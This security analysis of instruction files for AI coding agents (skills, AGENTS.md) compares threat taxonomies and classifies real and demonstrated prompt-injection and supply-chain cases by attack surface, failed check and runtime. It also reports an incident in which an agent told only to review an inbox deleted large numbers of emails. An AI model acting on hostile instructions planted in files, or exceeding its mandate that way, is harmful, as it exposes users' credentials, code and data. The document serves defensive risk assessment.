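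A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks. Anthropic recommends this kind of isolation whenever Claude Code runs without permission prompts. Someone has to set it up and decide which folders, credentials and sites the agent needs. A virtual machine separates the agent from the computer most thoroughly. Even then, the agent can damage any project folder it is allowed to change, and it can leak what it reads if it has network access.

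An attack can also affect the user's machine after a sandboxed session ends. If an agent inside a sandbox can edit Claude Code's configuration, a poisoned skill could add a hook that runs the next time the user starts Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to block changes to the configuration files and, after an unattended run, to review any files the agent could write to. Blocking changes also prevents the agent from making legitimate ones, so the user has to make those by hand.

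## How can these risks be classified by attack surface and runtime?

A practical way to classify an incident is by the surface where the attacker first gained control of what the agent reads, the check that failed, and the runtime that loaded the hostile text. The main published schemes instead sort by criteria such as the attacker's aim or the signs a scanner can find. Each suits a particular job, and the classification below borrows from several.

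A company can find gaps in its defences by sorting its safeguards by attack surface, which might show that it has none for hosting. It can also assign each fix to someone able to make it, such as the marketplace for vetting publishers or the runtime's maker for repairing the runtime. Investigators can use the same categories to compare incidents. ClawHavoc and AIR's experiment both ended with a stranger's program running on people's computers, but a careful review of the skill files could have caught ClawHavoc and would have found nothing hostile in AIR's skill.

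Without shared categories, even reports on the same file are hard to compare. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of voice-message, a skill that generates audio and passes an access token to a script. Snyk's scanner rated the handling of the token high severity and blocked the skill. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, reported missing user warnings, rated them medium severity and passed the skill. Two other scanners passed it and reported nothing about the token. A user who sees only the labels can't tell whether Snyk and NVIDIA found the same problem or different ones.

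### Schemes designed for skills

Li and colleagues give the most detailed scheme for skills, with 19 attack scenarios in seven categories: supply chain compromise, consent abuse, prompt injection, code execution, data exfiltration, persistence and multi-agent propagation. They group the categories into three layers, which cover how a malicious skill reaches users and gains authority, what it does once active, and how its effects outlast the session or spread to other agents. They also place each scenario in one or two phases of a skill's life, from creation through distribution and deployment to execution.

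Each scenario is labeled by origin. Seven follow from the specification, six from choices left to runtime makers, and six from the way marketplaces and package libraries distribute software. The labels help assign fixes to those who can make them. For example, a marketplace can act against lookalike names, while a runtime maker can confine a malicious script. But some labels are open to dispute, such as the one that attributes the consent gap to the specification.

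Other marks record how feasible a mitigation is and how strong the evidence is, so readers can tell plausible attacks from observed ones. Three scenarios rest only on reasoning about the architecture, including one in which a skill spreads hostile instructions from agent to agent.

The scheme is harder to apply to real incidents. Li and colleagues classify AIR's experiment as both indirect injection and post-installation modification. They define the latter as a change to the skill's content after installation, but they acknowledge that AIR changed only the page the skill referred to. The experiment also matches their remote code scenario, since the page contained instructions to download and run a script. Someone counting incidents by scenario could reasonably count this one two or three times.

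The scheme also omits some attack routes. Li and colleagues treat AGENTS.md mainly as a file that a malicious skill might overwrite, so they have no separate scenario for a poisoned rules file that a developer copies from a forum. They also have no scenario for a file that changes in transit. Their selection rules require an incident to involve skills specifically, but their list of seven incidents includes the Claude Code settings flaws, where the attacks used a project's settings rather than a skill.

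OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is a shorter list for practitioners, with a fixed severity for each entry:

- **Critical:** malicious skills, supply chain compromise
- **High:** over-privileged skills, insecure metadata, unsafe deserialization (software running code hidden in a data file while reading it), weak isolation
- **Medium:** update drift, poor scanning, no governance, cross-platform reuse

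This works well as a checklist because a company can check what it has done about each entry. It works less well for sorting incidents because the entries are of different kinds. A malicious skill is an attack, weak isolation is a weakness, and poor scanning is a failed defence. One incident can easily involve all three. OWASP cites ClawHavoc as evidence for malicious skills, supply chain compromise and unsafe deserialization, although under the last entry it describes a later download of malware.

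The fixed severities cause a similar problem. OWASP lists the Claude Code flaw CVE-2025-59536 under both supply chain compromise, rated critical, and update drift, rated medium. Neither rating depends on what the agent could reach. OWASP also links its entries to MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance framework that divides agent systems into seven layers. All ten entries map to the security and compliance layer, so that layer doesn't distinguish them.

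### Schemes based on attacks and their effects

The January 2026 review *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* classifies each attack along three dimensions. Delivery can be direct, indirect or through a protocol such as MCP. The form can be ordinary text, an attack on the meaning of code, or non-text content such as an image. The third dimension is whether the attack happens once, persists or spreads by itself. The Rules File Backdoor would count as indirect delivery through a repository, using text disguised through encoding.

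Unlike Li and colleagues' scheme, this one covers attacks in transit, including interception and DNS manipulation. The review also states that one attack can belong to several categories. But its delivery categories identify only where the hostile text was, not how it got there. A rules file poisoned through an accepted pull request gets the same label as one poisoned through a stolen account, although better code review would help with the first and better account security with the second.

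The size of the review's catalogue is unclear because the abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction gives 31 and 12. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) repeats the figure of 42. The inconsistency doesn't affect the three dimensions, but it makes the totals a poor measure of how many distinct attacks exist.

Scanner makers classify risks by what they can find in a file. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the Snyk report that includes the ClawHub scan, describes eight policies, although its table contains nine. It rates prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads as critical, and unsafe credential handling and secrets written into a skill as high. It rates exposure to third-party content, unverifiable dependencies, direct access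 to money, and changes to system services as medium.

These levels mostly reflect how strongly a finding suggests malice rather than how much harm could follow. For example, the report describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill regularly checks the Moltbook website and replaces its own instructions with any newer version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the site's operator could use this to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users. They rate such dependencies as only a medium risk in their table because many legitimate skills have them too.

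The policies also overlap heavily in practice. All 76 confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. OWASP misreports this result by saying that every malicious skill combined hostile code with hostile instructions.

Security teams often classify attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data. Yang and colleagues sorted their malicious skills into 11 tactics. Across both agents, attacks aimed at initial access succeeded most often, at 91.2%, and those aimed at sending data elsewhere succeeded least, at 67.2%.

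Sorting attacks by tactic helps a security team know what to look for after an attack, such as unexpected uploads. It doesn't help the team block the entry point, because the hostile command arrived in a skill file in every one of these tests, whatever the tactic. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also differed widely on commands that sent data elsewhere, so the combined rate of 67.2% isn't accurate for either tool.

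*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, also uses ATT&CK to choose its tests. Some of its ten attacks involve several techniques, because stealing a password and sending it away are separate steps. The study leaves out the attacker's preparations, which ATT&CK covers under a separate tactic. That is reasonable for testing an agent, but much of an attack through skills happens during preparation, when someone creates a lookalike account or fills a marketplace with clones.

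Researchers who build test collections need categories to make sure they haven't missed a kind of attack. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies each attack by its vector (code, instructions or both), its malicious behaviour and how the attacker inserts that behaviour. *SkillHarm* (2026) sorts attacks by when the harm occurs and which part of the agent's work the attacker compromises. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) divides risks into six families and 21 subcategories, including a mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does. *SkillsMetric* (2026) uses three layers, for attacks in code, on the host system and through meaning.

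These schemes can use the same term differently. *SkillsMetric* places supply chain attacks in the layer for meaning, beside prompt injection, because they exploit trust. OWASP lists supply chain compromise as a separate risk, while Gao and colleagues treat the supply chain as a possible source of many kinds of attack. Adding up "supply chain attacks" across these works would therefore combine counts of different things.

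### One label or several?

Gao and colleagues drew on 34 academic papers and 15 industry documents to build a common scheme that classifies each threat by its source (where it enters), mechanism (how it works) and target (what harm it is meant to cause). They then examined 168 existing threat categories and found that 99 did not specify a target. For example, "supply chain attack" may describe how malware arrived but not whether it steals passwords or deletes files.

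They also compared 90 pairs of categories from different scanners and test collections. Only one pair had the same meaning, while 26 partly overlapped, nine had one category inside the other, and 54 had no overlap. These proportions apply only to the chosen sample, but the examples show why category names are misleading. One collection uses "persistence" for programs that start automatically with the computer, and another uses "agent memory poisoning" for text that stays in an agent's memory, so someone who searched only for "persistence" could miss a poisoned AGENTS.md.

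Different labels can also make one problem look like several. In a skill called metamask, Cisco's scanner classified a command as a supply chain attack because it installed outside software without pinning the version. Another scanner, Caterpillar, classified the same command as data exfiltration, though its explanation described remote code execution.

Gao and colleagues conclude that one label per skill is not enough. Of the 317 malicious skills they analysed, 85.5% had at least two mechanisms and 53.3% had at least two targets. The conclusion seems right, but the figure for mechanisms is probably too high. The researchers combined the findings of three scanners, so the single command in metamask is counted as two mechanisms. A language model also helped fill in missing values, and people had not finished reviewing the values it added.

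*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of 98 sources, instead assigns each attack to exactly one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism and records everything else as separate tags. An attack that depends on a malicious skill or package belongs to the supply chain class even if it ends with a stolen password. This avoids counting an attack twice while keeping the other information, so the classification below also uses one primary category with additional tags.

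| Scheme | What it sorts by | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Category, attack layer and phase of a skill's life | Tracing a risk to the specification, the runtime or the marketplace | Poisoned project files as a way in, and changes in transit |
| OWASP | Ten named risks with fixed severities | Checking a company's defences | Differences in severity between runtimes |
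| *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* | Delivery, form and spread | Comparing attack techniques | How the attacker gained access to the file |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Signs in a skill's files | Scanning a marketplace | What a linked page will contain later |
| ATT&CK, as used by Yang and colleagues | The attacker's immediate aim | Detecting and investigating an attack | Which safeguard let the file through |
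| Gao and colleagues | Source, mechanism and target | Combining scanners' reports | Which safeguard failed, and the runtime's limits |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Decisive mechanism, with separate tags | Counting attacks in published research | A separate category for hosting |

### A rule for surface, failed check and runtime

The following classification is an illustration built from these schemes, not an established standard. It starts with the hostile text or code that the agent or its runtime loaded, and asks where the attacker first gained control of it. The answer is the primary surface:

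- **Content:** the attacker wrote the hostile text into an instruction file or supplied the whole file.
- **Hosting:** the attacker used control of a server, account or web address to change what it delivered, and the hostile text came from there.
- **Transport:** the publisher's copy was clean, but the copy that reached the agent was not.
- **Verification:** the attacker changed a record that decides what the agent accepts, such as a company's list of approved hashes.
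- **Runtime:** the attacker reached the agent directly through a flaw in the software that runs it.

Someone who publishes a malicious skill also controls the account that hosts it, so the case could count as both content and hosting. Under the rule, hostile text inside the attacker's own skill counts as content. The case counts as hosting if the attacker took over someone else's account or address, or if the hostile text was on an outside page.

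A second tag records which check people were relying on when the attack got through, or that there was none. This tag usually shows who can make the fix.

Severity then depends on what the runtime would have let the agent do, even if the attacker did less. AIR's script collected only email addresses, but it could have done more wherever it ran with the user's full access.

| Severity | What the attacker could do through the agent | Typical runtime |
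|---|---|---|
| Low | Mislead the user | Chat assistant without tools |
| Medium | Read or change the files of one project | Vendor-hosted sandbox |
| High | Use most of the access the user has | Terminal or editor agent without a sandbox |
| Critical | Use a company's publishing keys or live systems, with nobody present to refuse | Unattended build server |

The poisoned meeting-minutes skill has content as its primary surface in all four rows, so a company that knew only the surface could not decide how urgently to deal with it. For a pipeline of several agents, the severity should be rated for the most powerful agent that acts on the result.

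The runtime also affects whether an attack works. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested five runtimes with the same three models, and measured separately how often hostile text got into a file and how often the agent later acted on it. Of four kinds of text, SOUL.md, which describes an agent's identity, was the easiest to poison, with a success rate of 42.7% on average and 71.1% on OpenClaw. Agents obeyed hostile text most often when it was in AGENTS.md, in 50.9% of tests on average and 85.6% on the Nanobot runtime.

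These results suggest recording the file's name as well, since the file that is easiest to poison isn't the one that agents obey most. They also show why likelihood and severity should stay separate. In a runtime with a good sandbox, a successful attack would do limited damage even if the model were very obedient.

### Ten cases under the rule

The table applies the rule to attacks, flaws and demonstrations described earlier. Each severity is based on the settings in the original case, or on the runtime's usual settings if the case involved many users.

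| Case | Primary surface | Failed check | Who can fix the check | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules File Backdoor | Content | Human review that did not show hidden characters | Code hosts and editor makers | High |
| NVIDIA's malicious library and Codex | Content | Review that relied on the agent's summary | The company and the runtime maker | Medium |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Content | Folder trust that also covered new files | Runtime makers | High |
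| ClawHavoc | Content | None before publication | Marketplace | High |
| Paperclip clones | Content | No effective check after the files changed | Marketplace | High, or critical on build servers |
| MedusaLocker skill | Content | Approval that also covered a later download | Runtime maker | High |
| Claude Code settings flaw CVE-2025-59536 | Content | Trust prompt that came too late | Runtime maker | High |
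| AIR's clean skill | Hosting | Review that covered the skill but not the linked page | Marketplace and the company | High without a sandbox |
| Takeover of abandoned GitHub names | Hosting | Listing that identified a skill only by its address | Marketplace and GitHub | Not set, because no agent loaded a changed file |
| Plugin4Shell | Hosting | Pin that the runtime did not compare with the files | Runtime maker | High |

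Seven of the ten cases have content as their primary surface, but different organisations need to fix them. A marketplace needs to act on ClawHavoc, code hosts and editor makers on the Rules File Backdoor, and a runtime maker on the MedusaLocker skill. The failed check is therefore a better guide than the surface to who should act. The surface is more useful for finding attack routes that a company's safeguards do not cover.

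The counts don't show how common each kind of attack is, because the table includes researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes, and ClawHavoc is one row but involved more than a thousand malicious packages. Most severities are high because many of these cases involved agents running on people's own computers with few limits. Severities would vary more within one company that uses several runtimes.

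No case has transport as its primary surface, and no attack of that kind has been documented. Attackers may have easier options, or few people may compare the agent's copy with the publisher's, so attacks go unnoticed. The category is still worth keeping, because a company that deleted it could forget to check whether files were changed in transit.

Verification and runtime are absent from the primary column for a different reason. An attacker usually has to place hostile text somewhere before a check can miss it or a runtime can load it. One exception is ClawJacked, which OWASP describes as a flaw that let a malicious website break into an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's computer. The attack needed no instruction file, so its primary surface would be the runtime.

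### Where two careful people could disagree

AIR's experiment is difficult to classify because AIR wrote the skill, controlled the linked page and got the skill past a review. One person might classify it under content because the link was in the skill, and another under verification because the review missed the danger. Under the rule, it belongs to hosting, because the hostile text was never in the skill and AIR could deliver it only by changing its page. The failed-check tag records that the review covered only the skill's own files, so a company would know it also has to restrict or copy the outside page.

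The attacker behind the Paperclip clones also waited for installations before adding anything harmful, but put the hostile guide in the skill's own files, so the rule classifies the attack under content. Someone could argue for hosting, because the listing stayed the same while the repository behind it changed. In either case, the failed-check tag means that the skill should be checked again whenever it changes. The primary surface still matters for choosing how to check, because a hash of the skill would have detected the change to the clones but not the change to AIR's page.

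Under the rule, the AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder belongs under content rather than transport. It travelled over a network, but the attacker wrote the whole file, so there was no legitimate original to alter on the way. The failed-check tag records that the runtime trusted everything that later arrived in the folder.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer, but this answer holds because the attacker supplied the file whether it came from a web page or inside a downloaded archive. But if investigators can't tell whether a legitimate file changed on the server or on the way to the agent, they should record the surface as unknown.

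Claude Code's settings flaw could be classified as content, because the attacker supplied the project's files, or as runtime, because the settings took effect only when Claude Code applied them too early. Under the rule, it counts as content. Under either classification, the failed check would be the late trust prompt, so Anthropic would be responsible for the fix.

An incident needs more than one entry when the attacker used more than one route. In the TrojanPony campaign, the attacker published clones under its own account and used a stolen token to change a real developer's repositories. The clones belong under content and the altered repositories under hosting, because different defences would have helped against each.

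Researchers may disagree more about what counts as one incident than about which category it belongs to. Two researchers on Truong-Le and colleagues' project independently listed the attacks in their sources. Of the 367 different entries they produced, only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed on the primary class for 78.6% of the shared entries with complete labels. That is fairly good agreement for eight classes, but the figure excludes the entries that only one of them listed.

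They agreed much less often on where a safeguard takes effect, at 40.9%. The failed-check tag requires a similar judgment, so it may also be harder to apply consistently than the primary surface. An attack often gets past several checks, and people may differ on which one users were relying on. A company could reduce this problem by fixing the list of checks in advance and allowing more than one per incident.

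### What the scheme misses

The rule assumes an attacker, so it doesn't cover harm from well-meant but badly written instructions. Suppose the meeting-minutes skill included an instruction to delete old drafts after finishing, without defining "old". The agent could delete a user's only copy of something important, even though nobody had gained control of anything.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such skills among the 100 most used on skills.sh, where 5% handled credentials unsafely and 9% exposed the agent to third-party content. An attacker might later exploit one of these skills, or a skill might leave a password in a file that other people can read.

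An agent can also take harmful actions that are in neither the file's instructions nor the user's request. OWASP describes an incident in which Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large numbers of emails before someone stopped it. OWASP lists this incident under over-privileged skills and missing governance, where it fits reasonably well. In the surface scheme, it is best to record "no attacker" as the primary surface, along with the failed check and the runtime. Limiting an agent's access can protect users from both attacks and mistakes.

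The scheme also describes how an attack starts better than what happens afterward. Li and colleagues have a separate scenario for copies that remain after a marketplace removes a malicious skill, as happened with the Paperclip clones. Under the surface rule, those copies are part of the original incident, although finding and deleting them is a separate job. The rule also doesn't record the attacker's goal, so a security team would need to add an ATT&CK tactic to know whether to replace stolen passwords or restore damaged files.

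Finally, instruction files can also serve as a defence, so classifying them only as an attack surface is incomplete. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, adding an AGENTS.md about security cut the success rate of attacks through other project files by roughly 60%. A company that banned every AGENTS.md because of the risks would lose that protection.

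## Which risks remain after mitigation, and which design decisions cause them?

Some risk from instruction files remains even when a company is careful, and most of it comes from the design decisions that make the files useful. For example, skills are written in ordinary language, which lets people who can't program write them, but also means that no tool can reliably tell a hostile sentence from a legitimate instruction. A company can make an attack less likely and limit the damage, but it then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

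### Residual risk and accepted risk

Risk before mitigation is what a company would face if it did nothing. Residual risk is what remains once the chosen mitigations are in place. Accepted risk is residual risk that someone with the authority to decide has agreed to tolerate, on record and for a stated reason.

Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that skills linking to outside pages will cause harm this year. It moves its agents into a sandbox and lowers its estimate to 2%. If the head of engineering approves the remaining risk because links to up-to-date documentation save developers time, the company has accepted it. If nobody makes that decision, the risk is still 2%, but nobody has judged whether the links are worth it, and nobody is responsible for noticing if the risk grows.

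A decision to accept a risk can also go out of date. A risk estimate made when the agents could reach only project files is no longer reliable after someone connects them to the company's email.

A scan at the small company Workloft found both risks the company had accepted and risks nobody had chosen to keep. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner reported 276 serious findings. Alfred and Bob read every one and found nothing malicious, and 269 were false alarms. Of the seven accurate findings, three concerned agent settings that the company keeps "broad on purpose". The other four pointed to two old skills that still told the agent to read a credentials file directly, a practice the company had since replaced.

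The company now repeats the scan every night and sends an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. This keeps the alerts readable, but the three broad settings will presumably not trigger one even if the agents later gain access to something more valuable. The reason given for them, "on purpose", is also too short for a colleague to check a year later.

Alfred and Bob also planted ten malicious skills to test whether the scanner would block them before installation, and it blocked nine. The company is therefore still exposed to skills like the one the scanner missed. Ten skills are too few to measure that risk, since the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

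### What internet standards have to disclose

The rules for internet standards require designers to disclose which attacks still work. The IETF publishes its standards as Requests for Comments (RFCs), and every RFC must contain a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains what belongs in that section. Rescorla and Korver wrote it because these sections had historically been "relatively weak".

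The guidance requires authors to name the attacks that are out of scope and explain why, and to separate the in-scope attacks that the protocol stops from those it doesn't. It also recommends a clear description of the residual risk to users after mitigation. Such risk might come from a faulty implementation, a break in the protective technology, or a weakness in another system that the protocol relies on. Plugin4Shell is an example of a faulty implementation, because pins were a sound idea that four runtimes failed to carry out.

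Rescorla and Korver reproduce the security section of the email standard as an example of such a text. The section acknowledges that fairly casual users can send mail under someone else's address. It still advises against making sender addresses harder to set, because people have good reasons to send mail on another person's behalf or to direct replies elsewhere. It recommends signing the message itself instead. Because the section gives the reason for accepting this risk, later readers could ask whether the reason still held. Email providers have since added checks on the sender's domain, after forged mail became a much bigger problem.

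The guidance also requires authors to be specific when they rely on other protections. An author who tells users to run the protocol over a secure connection must specify what that connection has to provide. Similarly, advice to use a sandbox for skills means little unless it describes what the sandbox must block.

A standard for skills could adopt these questions but not the guidance's usual assumptions about attackers. Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at each end have not been compromised and that the attacker controls the network between them. Instruction files pose nearly the opposite danger, because a hostile file can arrive unaltered and then misdirect the agent that reads it.

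According to Li and colleagues, the Agent Skills specification makes no security guarantees and sets no security requirements for runtimes. It does warn that support for the field listing pre-approved tools may vary. An RFC-style security section would add that users therefore can't rely on the field to limit tool use.

### Six decisions and the risks they create

The table lists six design decisions and the risks they create. The last column gives the risk that remains if a company applies the mitigation well.

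| Decision | Benefit | Risk created | Best mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in ordinary language | People who can't program can describe a whole procedure | A hostile sentence looks like any other instruction | Review before installation, and a sandbox for what the review misses | Harm within the access that the skill needs |
| Approval tied to a name | Updates don't interrupt the user | A hostile edit inherits the old approval | Approval tied to a hash of the whole folder | Hostile edits that someone approves without noticing |
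| Descriptions loaded at startup | The agent can choose among many skills cheaply | Hostile text reaches sessions that never use the skill | Careful review of descriptions, and fewer skills per project | The agent still chooses by text that the author wrote |
| Automatic reading of a folder's file | Nobody has to explain the project in each session | Anyone who can write to the folder can direct the agent | Trust for named project folders only, with a new request when the file changes | Hostile edits inside an accepted change to the project |
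| External links | The agent gets current documentation | The page can change after the review | A reviewed copy that the company stores itself | Missed hostile lines, and outdated copies |
| Declarations without enforcement | Authors don't have to list everything a skill might need | Users rely on limits that don't exist | Limits that the company sets in the runtime | Misuse of access that the company has to allow |

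Writing instructions in ordinary language is probably the hardest of these decisions to reverse, because developers have already rejected a stricter format. Each ChatGPT Plugin needed a list of permitted operations. Li and colleagues attribute the plugins' low adoption partly to the programming skill needed to write that list and partly to the format's inability to describe multi-step procedures. A new format that required the same full list would be safer, but many of today's skill authors couldn't use it.

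Li and colleagues point out that reviewers should read the header of a SKILL.md more closely than the body, because descriptions are loaded at startup and the header reaches the model even if the agent never opens the body. Reviewers might understandably do the opposite, since the header is short and the body is long.

Skills' tool declarations are often missing or incomplete. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 (13%) declared any tools. Of those declarations, 59% understated what the skill's files could do (88% on ClawHub and 31% on SkillsMP). A language model inferred most of these abilities by reading the files, so the understatement figures depend on its judgement.

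Earlier research on Android apps and browser extensions found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it didn't request, so its developer has a reason to request many, while a skill can use tools it never listed. If runtimes enforced declarations, many skill authors would probably start declaring too much, leaving users with enforced limits that were often too loose.

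### Which risks need a new specification?

Li and colleagues judged that nine of their 19 attack scenarios can be mitigated within the present specification, eight need the specification to change, and two remain open.

| Judgement | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Can be mitigated now (9) | Lookalike names; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; packages that a model invented and an attacker later registered; hostile text in outside content; malicious scripts; unpinned dependencies; poisoned instruction files; altered configuration |
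| Needs a new specification (8) | The consent gap; changes after installation; declarations without enforcement; code fetched from the web; theft of credentials, environment variables or source code; spread between agents |
| Open (2) | Hostile instructions written into the skill itself; copies that survive takedown |

A risk in the top row can remain after mitigation. For instance, a marketplace can check that every package a skill names exists, but an attacker may register a missing name before the skill's author corrects it.

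Li and colleagues seem too pessimistic about data theft. They attribute six scenarios to runtime makers and consider three of them fixable now, but say the other three, all kinds of data theft, need a new specification. They argue that a monitor can't distinguish theft from normal use unless the skill has declared which files and sites it needs.

A runtime doesn't have to make that distinction if it keeps the secrets out of reach. Claude Code's cloud sessions already hold the user's full GitHub token outside the machine where the agent works. Alfred and Bob ran their third-party scanner with no network connection and no environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and often include passwords and keys. A runtime could start a skill's scripts the same way. Li and colleagues count malicious scripts as fixable now because a sandbox can contain them, and the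 same sandbox could protect credentials.

A runtime that withheld credentials by default would need exceptions for skills that can't work without a password or key. That would be roughly one skill in eight, since Pandey and colleagues found signs of credential access in 13% of the skills they examined. Users could grant these exceptions by hand. Declarations would make this easier, but companies don't have to wait for them. Theft of source code is harder to prevent, because a coding agent has to read the code and often has to connect to a site such as GitHub that could receive a stolen copy. Two of the three kinds of data theft therefore seem to belong in the top row, with the theft of source code staying where it is.

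Li and colleagues write that the specification defines no way to flag installed copies of a skill that a marketplace has withdrawn. The judgement that nothing yet solves the problem of surviving copies is therefore partly right, but this seems more like a missing feature than an unsolved problem. A runtime maker could even publish its own list of hashes of malicious skills and block them from loading, much as browser makers remotely disable malicious extensions.

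Such a list would catch exact copies but not altered ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names and from new accounts. A skill's name is part of its SKILL.md, so renaming it changes the file's hash. The list could also include a hash for each script, but an attacker can change that hash with a small edit to the script.

Deleting every copy of a skill might not be enough. *MalSkillBench* describes an attack in which one use of a skill makes every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. An agent might also rebuild a deleted skill from leftovers such as old transcripts, cached files and entries in its memory. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 88 cases of this kind. The attack succeeded in all 88 without a defence, and in 66 with a fixed set of rules. A more thorough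 defence removed the leftovers it could find, then tracked any remaining material from the deleted skill and blocked risky attempts to save or run it. The attack still succeeded in ten cases, but the defence didn't block any legitimate tasks.

These cases show that a deleted skill can return, but because they used dummy data and simulated effects, they don't measure how often it would. They are evidence that the wider problem is still unsolved. A company that finds a malicious skill should search the agent's memory and configuration as well as the skills folder, and replace any password the agent could access.

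### How should a risk catalogue and a design rationale refer to each other?

A design rationale records why designers chose one design over another. A risk catalogue lists the system's known risks, their mitigations, and what remains of each risk after mitigation. When designers accept a risk, the rationale should include their reason, and the catalogue should record whether that reason still holds.

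Designers may have let agents automatically read files like the AGENTS.md found in a Downloads folder because they expected users to control the folders they work in. According to Forever Security, people are usually expected to check the file when they first work in a folder and trust it from then on. Both expectations assume that no stranger can add a file later. The catalogue's entry for planted files should state that assumption and link to the design decision that relies on it.

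In October 2026 the firm showed that a web page can save an AGENTS.md to Downloads. The catalogue's maintainer could then mark the assumption as false for that folder and follow the link to the decision. The designers might stop trusting Downloads, or accept the risk again for a different reason. Without the link, the recorded rationale would still include a reason that is no longer true. The firm's view that vendors have nothing to patch, because the agent works as designed, also looks weaker when the design's assumption is written next to it.

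The rationale should also link back to the catalogue. Suppose a runtime maker wants to stop asking users to approve a skill again each time it changes, because users find the requests annoying. The maker could follow the links to every risk that the requests were meant to reduce and see what would get worse without them.

A single document is simpler because readers find the reason next to the risk and nobody has to maintain links. RFCs, for example, include the security section in the standard itself, which makes it hard to publish a design without admitting its weaknesses.

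But a rationale changes when the design does, whereas new attacks on skills appear every few weeks. Risks and design decisions also don't match one to one. AIR's experiment depended on instructions in ordinary language, an external link, and an approval that didn't cover the linked page, so a joint document organised by decision would have to describe that risk three times or choose one place for it. The information also has different owners, because the Agentic AI Foundation maintains the specification, while the possible damage depends on each runtime and company.

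Two documents can become inconsistent if people update only one. Giving each decision and risk a permanent number helps prevent this, as does a program that flags a risk whenever someone edits a linked decision. Both documents should also be short. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF proposes additions to RFC 3552 and warns that changes to the guidance have to be brief because participants can't spend huge amounts of time on security text.

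One document is probably enough for a small team with a single runtime. For Agent Skills, two linked documents make more sense, along with a short section in the specification, as in the RFC model, that names the attacks it doesn't stop. Someone who reads only the specification would then still learn about those attacks.

### A model entry for external instruction sources

The entry below is for an imaginary company whose developers use terminal agents. It covers the risk that AIR's experiment demonstrated.

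| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A skill tells the agent to follow an outside page, and someone changes the page after the review |
| Primary surface | Hosting |
| Failed check | A review that covered the skill's files but not the page |
| Runtime | Terminal agents on developers' computers. Build servers may not load skills that follow outside pages |
| Design decision | Skills may link to outside instructions, because a model's knowledge of new tools is often out of date |
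| Severity before mitigation | High: the page's owner could use most of the developer's access |
| Mitigation | Store a reviewed copy of the page and change the link to point to it. Run the agent in a sandbox without credentials and with a short list of approved sites. Require a person's approval for new packages |
| Remainder | A reviewer may miss a hostile line, a copy may become outdated, and a misled agent could still damage the project or leak it through an approved site |
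| Severity after mitigation | Medium |
| Owner | Head of developer tools |
| Acceptance | Approved by the head of engineering for 12 months, because developers need the documentation and can restore a damaged project from backups |
| Reopen if | Agents gain access to email, customer data or publishing keys; the sandbox's default limits change; or an attack gets through a copied page or an approved site |

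The company doesn't ban external links, because a ban would remove too many skills. PromptArmor found that 522,456 of 1,046,413 skills refer to an outside web address. Fewer skills, 12.5% in AIR's survey, rely on untrusted instruction sources, though Li and colleagues note that those skills had 6.7 million installations between them. If the company's 100 skills resemble the ones in these surveys, about 50 mention an outside address, but only 12 or 13 send the agent to an untrusted page for instructions, which is few enough pages for one person to copy and review.

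The entry also doesn't depend on reviewers recognising a bad link. Hoppe points out that the only clear warning sign in AIR's skill was an address that contained the product's name. A reviewer would have had to know or look up Google's real address.

Li and colleagues class hostile text in outside content as a risk that companies can mitigate now, by having the runtime treat everything the agent retrieves as untrusted and clean it before use. This works for a skill that summarises the news, where the agent has no reason to obey the articles, but not for a skill that follows a page of setup instructions, because cleaning would remove the instructions it needs. These should be separate scenarios, and the second needs a stored copy of the page instead.

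A stored copy would have stopped AIR's attack, because the company's agents would have kept reading the genuine documentation saved during the review. If the page had been malicious from the start, the company would have had to rely on its reviewer and, if the reviewer missed the problem, on the sandbox.

Stored copies need regular checks, because outdated setup instructions can make an agent install a software version with known flaws. A program could compare each copy with the live page every week and send any differences to the reviewer. These routine updates wouldn't reopen the entry.

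The head of developer tools, who can change the sandbox and the links, owns the entry for that reason. The skill's author would be a poor owner, since in AIR's case the author was the attacker. A different manager accepts the remaining risk so that the person who maintains the safeguards isn't the only one judging whether they are good enough.
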